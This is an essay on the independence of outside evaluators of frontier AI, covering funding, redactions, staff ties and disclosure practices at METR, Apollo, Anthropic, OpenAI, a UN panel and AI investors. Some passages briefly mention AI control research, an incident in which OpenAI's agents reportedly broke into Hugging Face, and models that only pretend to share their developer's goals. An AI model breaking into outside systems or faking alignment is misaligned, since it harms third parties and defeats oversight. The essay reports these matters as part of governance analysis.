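- Companies should not retaliate over an unflattering report, in court or otherwise, and evaluators should have funding that would survive one.
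- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter's ownership rule is stricter than AEF-1's control clause because it covers every frontier AI company, not only the one being tested. The letter's ban on other significant business is stricter still, and Accenture's work on Claude would seem to breach it.

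More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others came from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and Artificial Analysis, organizations that could gain work or influence if companies followed its advice. The letter lists the signers' affiliations, which makes that interest easy to see.

Anthropic announced its own terms on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees would have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and could use its internal tools. Anthropic could require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the company could not veto what METR published. These terms were a clear improvement on those for Mythos 5.1, because a right to cut confidential details is much narrower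 than an opportunity to edit the text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence mainly in terms of money and control. Evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm as big as Accenture could pass this test even while doing a lot of business with Anthropic, because it would survive without that business. METR gets more access and has broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, which include Accenture and SecureBio.

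Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

OpenAI gave access to a wider group of evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Using four evaluators comes closer to meeting the letter's second condition than relying mostly on one. The agreed scope could exclude the most important problem, so readers need to know what it leaves out.

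The four also have different financial ties. METR takes no money from developers, Apollo normally charges them, and Transluce has received donations from OpenAI employees. Goodfire has received an investment from OpenAI's main competitor. If all four reached the same conclusion about a model, a reader could be fairly confident that no single funding source explained it.

On September 29, frontier AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

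The effect of this promise will depend on what the companies count as independent. Anthropic's October criteria would allow an auditor to also sell consulting services to the company if it didn't depend on the income, while the forum's letter would rule out an auditor with significant consulting contracts. American rules for financial auditors are closer to the letter. They ban many consulting services for audit clients, since a firm may go easy on a small audit to protect a large consulting contract. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose an auditor with a serious conflict of interest would mainly risk embarrassment.

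### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed example of how these arrangements work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published it on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would interest investors because the company plans to use AI to build better AI.

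METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

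The main number came from an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic had adapted from one by Epoch AI. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

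METR discloses that Anthropic did not pay it but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. That is roughly half a year of one person's time, spent on a company with more than 5,000 employees, which helps readers judge how thorough the assessment could have been.

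Bak-Coleman, citing the report's section on disclosures, writes that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist's answer to the question on simultaneous employment is still "no", which is correct because job talks aren't employment. A reader who checked only that answer would miss the talks. A US government bank examiner negotiating for a job at a bank would generally have to stay out of decisions affecting that bank.

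The redactions do more to limit what a reader can learn. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company accelerates its research. But it is also a commercial reason, and outsiders can't check whether each deletion was necessary for that purpose.

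METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether a finding relied heavily on it, which makes the redactions less damaging. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The conclusions therefore rest on evidence that METR saw and the public didn't. A company that can delete evidence but not conclusions has limited power to mislead, because the evaluator can still report what it thinks after seeing everything. But readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An evaluator's interests can more easily influence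 its conclusions when the evidence is ambiguous and unpublished, so the job talks matter more than they would if METR had published all of its data.

It is not clear which result Anthropic would have preferred, since rapid acceleration could attract both investors and regulators.

A companion paper provides some evidence that METR could disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning. This criticism was published even though Anthropic had the same right to redact that review.

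SecureBio's policy would restrict redactions more tightly. Developers may see its reports in advance and identify confidential business information, but they may not remove a result for being unfavorable. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI on FrontierMath gave less protection against such tuning.

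### Should developers pay for their own evaluations?

Apollo argues that companies in other industries routinely pay for audits and safety tests, and that few people think charities should pay for a trillion-dollar developer's evaluations. Fees also let an evaluator grow with demand. An evaluator that relies on donations can lose its funding when a foundation changes its priorities, however good its work is. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding "unpredictable and insufficient," and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

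Paid evaluators have an incentive to please their clients. Even if a contract bans fees that depend on the result, the evaluator still has a reason to please the client, because it wants to be hired again. For example, an evaluator with five clients that each pay $2 million a year could receive its whole fee for a harsh report and then lose a fifth of its income when that client went elsewhere.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays an evaluator can affect its judgments. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. The change was concentrated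 in bonds where Standard & Poor's could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker.

The study is useful because it compares ratings of the same bonds before and after the source of payment changed. But an AI evaluator usually publishes much more of its reasoning than a rating agency does, and it has only a handful of possible clients. Having so few clients could make the conflict of interest worse, since losing one would hurt the evaluator more.

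METR, by contrast, says that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research it considers most promising and also helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator that takes no fees from developers has no such income to lose over an unfavorable finding, and it can study questions that no developer would pay anyone to investigate.

Donations are also less scarce than they were, at least for METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Assuming a full-time researcher costs $500,000 a year, the staff time for the November assessment would have cost about $265,000. The new commitments would cover that more than 250 times over. METR has other projects to pay for, and few evaluators can raise this much, but money doesn't appear to limit its assessments, though it still needs companies to give it access.

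Donations can also bias evaluators, whether or not the donors worry about AI. Transluce's figures show that donations can come from people whose wealth depends on the companies being tested. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier companies, which addresses the most direct form of this problem, but it still receives free tokens from the companies it assesses.

Who pays an evaluator may matter less than who chooses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. In bank supervision, payment and choice are separate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. The banks have to pay even if they dislike the findings, and they can't hire a friendlier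 examiner.

AI companies still choose most of their evaluators and decide how much to show them. Under those conditions, a donation-funded evaluator has one less reason to please the company than a paid one, so METR's approach is more credible than Apollo's for public claims about risk. Apollo's approach is better suited to routine large-scale testing, and its reports would be easier to judge if each stated the fee and the share of Apollo's income that came from the client.

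## Do donors, careers and access compromise outside evaluators?

An evaluator that takes no fees from AI developers still needs donors, staff and access to models. Some of the biggest donors have owned shares in the developers, some staff used to work for them, and only the developers can grant access to an unreleased model. These ties are indirect, because they run through a donor, relative, colleague or possible future job rather than a direct payment or stake.

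Joe Bak-Coleman, one of the researchers who searched social media studies for undisclosed industry ties, makes the fullest case against outside evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) and a sequel published five days later. The first essay looks at the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Its donors have spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. The second essay looks for gaps in AEF-1.

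Bak-Coleman mainly asks whether the public can reasonably trust this arrangement, whatever the people in it intend. He borrows his test from METR, which tells its staff to write down any potential conflict on a risk assessment and ask whether publishing the details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment." He thinks the whole network fails this test. He compares it to inspections of BP and Shell funded through charities that oil investors had set up, and asks whether anyone would trust those inspectors.

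The comparison with oil investors fits the donors' shares but not their motives. Fear of oil isn't usually why people invest in it, but several of these donors say they got involved with AI companies because they thought AI was dangerous. Their beliefs and their shares may influence them in opposite directions, and nobody can say which influence is stronger.

### The gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman complains that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and that about a third are self-citations. AEF-1 appears to draw on none of the older research on conflicts of interest, which may explain why it has no look-back period. Bak-Coleman also gives three cases that the employment question misses.

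One example is the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, where Bak-Coleman found them, so the case is stronger evidence against the checklist than against METR.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024. He later coauthored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Given the card's date, a medical journal's 36-month disclosure rule would cover the consulting, as would PNAS's 48-month rule.

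The last is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on evaluations and infrastructure for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His old job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Bak-Coleman cites a September 2025 post on Cunningham's website for the move, so a one-year cooling-off period would probably have kept Cunningham off the OpenAI part of the report.

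Neither man seems to have hidden anything, since each lists his tie on his own website. But few readers of an evaluation will look up the websites of everyone who worked on it.

Bak-Coleman overstates the problem when he says that under AEF-1 somebody with a job offer could "still be considered independent." A recent job at the company under test surely falls under the standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an evaluator would find it hard to defend leaving it out. But a colleague of the person with the conflict often decides what is relevant, and a specific question takes that decision away from them.

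His point about control by competitors is sound. His example is Goodfire, an assessor of OpenAI in which Anthropic invested. He fairly acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it does, Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI. The investment was already public when OpenAI chose Goodfire, so OpenAI could protect itself, but a slanted report would still mislead everyone else.

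The complaint about relatives is weaker, since most of the American rules in science and finance wouldn't reveal a sister's shares either.

| Tie | Specific question in AEF-1's checklist? | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about a future job at the company | No | American bank examiners generally have to step aside |
| Job or consulting that ended last year | No | Medical journals look back 36 months, PNAS 48 |
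| A competitor's equity in the evaluator | Yes | Heart-guideline panels also count ties to competitors |
| A sibling's shares | No | Most American rules stop at spouses, dependents or the household |
| A donor's shares in an AI company | No | Journals require the funder's name but not its investments |

The last row matters most to Bak-Coleman's argument about donors, and other fields offer the least help with it. A drug company that pays for a trial has an obvious interest in the drug, but readers can't tell from a foundation's name on a report what its founders own.

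### One chain of money

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, and he was also a nonvoting observer on its board. A *New York Times* article of November 19, 2026, excerpted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reported that their stake would be worth billions of dollars but gave no exact figure. The article also calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits that work on AI safety.

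The couple are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

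A stake in Anthropic is thus linked, through a foundation and a grant, to an investigation of Anthropic's biggest rival. Moskovitz also gave money to OpenAI early on and later fell out with its leaders, which could also count as an interest. None of this shows that he or Coefficient influenced what Redwood found, and the $36 million may not have come from Anthropic shares, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. But a reader who saw only "Redwood Research, a nonprofit" would not know about these connections.

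Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some of these stakes now belong to charities. Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from selling the shares. That is a real sacrifice, and it removes the simplest motive. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing," which someone trying to push up the share price wouldn't say.

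The transfer doesn't remove the interest altogether, because a charity that owns shares has more to give away when the price rises. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds evaluators.

Suppose a charity holds $5 billion of shares in one AI company, gives away 5% of their value each year, and spends $10 million of that on an evaluator. If a damning report lowers the share price by 5% and the charity cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses $500,000 a year, which could pay for a researcher. An evaluator that the company paid $10 million directly could lose all of it. The charity might also be pleased with the report, since it funds the evaluator to find dangers. On these assumptions, a donor's stake puts much less pressure on an evaluator than a fee from the company would.

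The money also passes through intermediaries. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program that Coefficient had funded at RAND, an American research institute. If that is part of the $71 million METR announced in August, it is about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. Without evidence of such an understanding, the payment shows only that METR has a funder whose own funder has ties to Anthropic.

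### The donors to come

These chains will probably become more common. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so evaluators have some time to decide whose money to accept.

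An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, describes a conflict of interest that could have arisen from sincere decisions, without anyone planning it. The effective altruism movement named AI safety as a top cause, its members joined AI companies to work on it, and some of those companies became enormously valuable. Their staff's wealth now funds organizations that the movement supports, including some that evaluate those companies.

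METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies would stop the most direct version of this loop, but it would be less effective when the money passes through an intermediary. If 200 Anthropic employees gave shares to a foundation, and the foundation gave METR a grant, METR's direct donor would be the foundation. METR could still refuse the grant, but it would first have to find out who the foundation's donors were.

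Evaluators who turn down a funder have few others to turn to. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards. Developers did 68% of them internally, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear across different developers' cards, and their funding is concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more than chance would produce. Developers also fund some of these evaluators.

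Agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence when their funding is concentrated. If three organizations that depend on one donor reach the same conclusion, a reader can't rule out that the donor's preferences influenced all three, perhaps only through the choice of whom to fund. The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so the actual funding network may be denser or more varied.

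### Colleagues and friends

Gyges published his essay on September 16, 2026, in response to Dario Amodei's proposal that AI companies give employee-like access to outsiders such as METR. He answers the question in his title with "No." He thinks METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to watch it, and that it can stay there only as long as Anthropic allows.

Gyges's evidence of closeness includes a disclosure in which METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which also hosts some of the companies' staff. He compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. He adds that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its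 president, Daniela Amodei. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient once funded, and several of METR's prominent staff used to work at Coefficient.

People who share an office have a reason to be gentle with one another, and few disclosure forms would cover it. Sharing an office can also help an evaluator, since an engineer may tell a friend over lunch about a problem that never reached the official report. Gyges praises METR's candor but doesn't give it much credit for disclosing its ties voluntarily. His argument would have been much harder to make without that disclosure.

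Working for a company can also turn someone against it. Bak-Coleman gives Page Hedley as one example of the revolving door. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for an effective altruist funder and now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. In 2025 he helped lead a public campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. His old job is worth disclosing, but a reader who assumed it biased him in OpenAI's favor would have been wrong.

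METR has about 35 employees, Gyges says, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes heavy investment in hiring, but no plausible amount of hiring would close that gap. A small team has to take more of what the company tells it on trust, which makes its conflicts of interest more serious, although being small isn't itself a conflict.

Gyges's harshest claim is that METR is complicit in a lie because it didn't object when Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. But *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, that its early work on them consisted of informal pilots, and that it had never meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight." METR's work inside Anthropic is far more extensive now, so readers can no longer rely on that statement alone to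 know what to expect of it.

### Who can be sent home?

For an evaluator that refuses fees, access may be the most valuable thing a company can offer. METR needed it to assess how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and donors' money couldn't have replaced it. An evaluator that embarrasses a company might lose its access, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this. A checklist that records an evaluator's access can't record what the evaluator feared losing.

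A company can apply this pressure without ending an evaluator's access. It could offer five days of testing next time instead of ten, or reply to questions slowly. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the company was punishing the evaluator or was just busy. The evaluator might also soften its wording in advance, without anyone asking.

Government testers also depend on AI developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify whether the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. The institute has plenty of technical expertise and doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it could test only what OpenAI gave it time and access to test, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on the results.

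*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on the whole arrangement as well as on the evaluator. The paper proposes that access have written terms lasting several years, and that participants be able to publish, repeat and continue an evaluation. It applies these conditions to Kenya's part in a joint international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

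An evaluator with a multi-year contract would be less afraid of displeasing the company, though she would still worry as renewal approached. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that nobody spends years getting comfortable with the people she assesses. However, a new evaluator knows less about where a company's problems are. The paper also warns that a developer can undermine an evaluation by exercising too much control over the evaluator's notes and records.

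### An unwelcome review

A review from May 2026 is the best evidence that METR can disappoint Anthropic and stay on good terms with it. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and anything weaker, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used the model.

METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. It criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse response options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR said that based only on the evidence in the report, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low.

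METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence gathered since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also wrote an updated review to match changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report, but advised readers to use the original, whereas an evaluator trying to spare Anthropic's feelings would probably have recommended the updated version.

Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. That is reassuring, but this was a fairly easy case because METR had criticized the quality of an argument while accepting its conclusion, which did Anthropic little harm. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. No published review has yet made such a finding, so how Anthropic would treat METR afterward is untested.

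Readers also can't tell from published reviews whether a company blocked others. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. These were older terms, and METR expected different ones in future. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can learn very little from the fact that every published one survived the process unless they also know how many reviews the evaluator began.

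### The UN panel

A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members review evidence for governments and don't test models themselves. The Secretary-General proposes them, UN member states appoint them, and they serve in a personal capacity.

The panel's preliminary report named its funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts they gave. It included no declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that other international bodies have rules for this:

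- The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects confidential disclosures, which a standing committee reviews.

The paper called for the AI panel to publish each member's full declaration of interests and set up a conflict-of-interest committee that could require members to recuse themselves. It said that the missing declarations were not evidence of capture and that members' integrity was not in doubt. It also pointed out that the panel warned against relying on developers' tests of their own models, but based many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them.

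Tucker and colleagues disclosed an interest of their own: Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published them, added that it receives money from the Omidyar Network, the source of one of the grants they questioned.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in Byline Times on September 25, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss. But "close ties to donors" covers a wide range of situations. A member whose laboratory gets half its budget from an Anthropic investor has a serious conflict, while one who spoke four years ago at a conference that the investor helped to fund has hardly any. Itemized declarations like those the European Medicines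 Agency publishes would let readers see the difference.

### Would anyone be left?

People usually defend these arrangements by saying that nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer, taken a grant from someone who invested in one, or shared an office with its staff. Anthropic lists expertise as its first requirement for an evaluator, including knowing how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's goals, which an ordinary accountant wouldn't know.

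The shortage may be less severe than this suggests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent evaluation. The large firms would bring other conflicts, however. Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators, though according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

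The number of people a stricter rule would exclude depends mostly on whether it covers competitors. An evaluator might have twelve researchers, of whom three left OpenAI, three left Anthropic and two left Google in the past four years, and four never worked for a developer. A four-year ban that applied only to the company being tested would leave nine people to assess OpenAI, nine to assess Anthropic and ten to assess Google. If the ban also covered the company's competitors, as Bak-Coleman's argument about Goodfire would suggest, only the four who never worked for a developer could assess any of the three companies.

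Those four might do worse evaluations than the full twelve, particularly if the other eight know which questions a developer would prefer not to answer. The heart-guideline panels let people with ties speak but not vote, a compromise that would keep all twelve involved and leave the conclusions to the four. Listing the other eight's previous jobs in the report would not exclude anyone.

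## What do investors, bloggers and journalists disclose?

Many of the most widely read claims about AI come from investors, newsletter writers and journalists, who neither build nor test frontier models. Some of them answer to a regulator or an editor, but the others decide for themselves what to tell their readers. Nobody can make a blogger write down their conflicts of interest, as METR can with its staff.

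### Fund managers and venture investors

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. He also predicted that trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centers and electricity before the end of the decade.

Leopold Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm to bet on AGI when he published "Situational Awareness". The essay's opening page ends with a note that he used to work at OpenAI but had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The note addresses the concern that he was leaking secrets, but the page doesn't mention the firm.

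Aschenbrenner was open about the firm elsewhere. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him that same month as the founder of an investment firm. His seminar biography from that September, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), names Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as the firm's main backers. The biography is a good disclosure, and adding one sentence from it to the opening page would have fixed the disclosure there.

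The fund later invested in much of what the essay had said the world would need, including data-center operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). Goldman (2026) describes the fund as an investment thesis drawn from the essay. Aschenbrenner already held this view when he invested, so the investments can't be why he formed it, but they do give him a reason not to abandon it. In an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ChanaMessinger wrote that the hedge fund idea "makes me nervous," but expected the essay's influence on governments to matter more than the fund. A government that followed the essay's advice and built more power plants and data centers could also raise the value of the fund's holdings.

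American fund managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must list those holdings publicly within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The list leaves out private stakes, short positions and borrowing. All three mattered in July 2026, when AI infrastructure shares fell and the fund lost 67% in a month. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. If a fund borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own, a 10% fall in its holdings costs investors 40% of their money. A leveraged investor therefore has far more reason to want good news about AI than someone who owns the same shares outright.

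The fund also tried to sell $3.5 billion of its stake in Anthropic, which was still private. That week Aschenbrenner was preparing to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Neither tie to Anthropic appeared on the quarterly list.

Making funds disclose everything could help rivals trade against them, though. According to Roytburg, rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, expecting that he would have to sell. A fund manager who writes about AI could avoid this by disclosing only the direction and rough size of his bets and whether he has borrowed to make them, which would tell most readers what they need to know.

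Venture investors mostly own shares in private companies, so the quarterly lists miss nearly everything they hold. Andreessen Horowitz attaches a standard notice to its articles warning that it may have invested in the companies it discusses. The notice links to a list of investments, which omits companies that haven't given the firm permission to name them. Nathan Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, does better by stating in the report that its authors have invested in some of the companies it cites and linking to the firm's portfolio. Marking those companies where they appear in the text would be better still.

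### A founder who praised his supplier

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, which he called the best open model in the world. In a post that The Decoder quotes, he gave much of the credit to Glaive, a company that generates artificial training data: "GlaiveAI is the reason this worked so well."

Shumer had invested in Glaive and hadn't mentioned it, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, the investment would probably count as a connection worth disclosing.

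The larger problem was that the model didn't perform as Shumer had claimed, which a disclosure wouldn't have revealed. Outsiders discovered this within days by running the model themselves. VentureBeat reports that Shumer apologized and said he "got ahead of himself," but didn't fully explain why the model fell short of his claims. His interest in Glaive gave readers a reason to check those claims, but they could do so only because he had released the model.

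In February 2026 Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay arguing that AI was about to transform office work. This time he told readers near the start that he had spent years building an AI start-up and investing in the field. This was a much better disclosure, although he didn't list the investments. The essay also gave readers less to test. Advisor Perspectives (2026) complained that its 4,783 words included no data showing that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work. In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, Brown calls Shumer simply an "investor," a useful label for journalists to adopt when they quote people like him.

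### The scenario that moved the market

On February 22, 2026, the newsletter Citrini Research published an essay set in June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that US unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have collapsed. The preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction." It credits "our friend Alap Shah" with posing the question behind the essay but doesn't mention that he is an investor.

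Shah was chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management and, according to *Meet Alap Shah* (Das, 2026), also chief executive of Littlebird, an AI start-up. Two days after the essay appeared, he told Bloomberg TV that his firm was betting against businesses it expected AI to disrupt, and that "we own a lot of semiconductors." A fund of software shares fell 4.8% after the essay, while three big Asian chipmakers each rose more than 2.5% (Taipei Times, 2026).

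Shah didn't give the size of his positions, but someone with $10 million bet against that software fund and $10 million invested in those chipmakers would have made more than $700,000. Shah said the reaction surprised him, and nothing suggests that he wrote the essay to move prices. His disclosure to Bloomberg was good because it gave the direction of both bets, though it would have been more useful before people sold their shares.

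James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, had different interests. According to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, he told Bloomberg that Citrini's model portfolio held Nvidia, Alphabet and other AI-related shares, and that Citrini hadn't bet against three companies whose shares fell after the essay named them. So he had little to gain from a crash. But he sells subscriptions, and a widely read essay advertises them. He said he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had known how the market would react.

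American law places few restrictions on newsletters like this. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that publishers of genuine newsletters don't have to register as investment advisers if their advice is impersonal. Fraud law still applies, but it doesn't generally require publishers to list their shares. And because this newsletter presented a scenario rather than a forecast, nobody can score its accuracy in 2028.

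The best-known rebuttal also came from an interested party. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, which makes its money trading shares, published a detailed reply by its strategist Frank Flight. Ken Griffin controls both that firm and the hedge fund Citadel, which bought most of Aschenbrenner's listed shares in July at a discount of more than 10%. Flight used economic data that readers can check, so his employer's interests matter less than if he had only offered an opinion.

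### Former employees and their shares

Readers can't tell from "formerly at OpenAI" in a writer's biography whether she still owns shares in the company, and no general rule requires her to disclose this when she writes about AI.

Until 2024, some former OpenAI employees couldn't explain their position because their exit agreements barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, refused, and said publicly that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after journalists published the terms.

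Kokotajlo's disclosure is unusually good because it gives the stake as a share of his wealth. A $1 million holding matters more to a person with $1.2 million than to one with $100 million. The disclosure also shows that he was willing to lose a lot of money to keep his freedom to criticize, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right, and he now has a reputation as a forecaster to protect.

People who join an AI company also face conflicts of interest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, publicly discussed whether he should accept its shares. A critic had argued that someone who helps shape Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that a model is unsafe.

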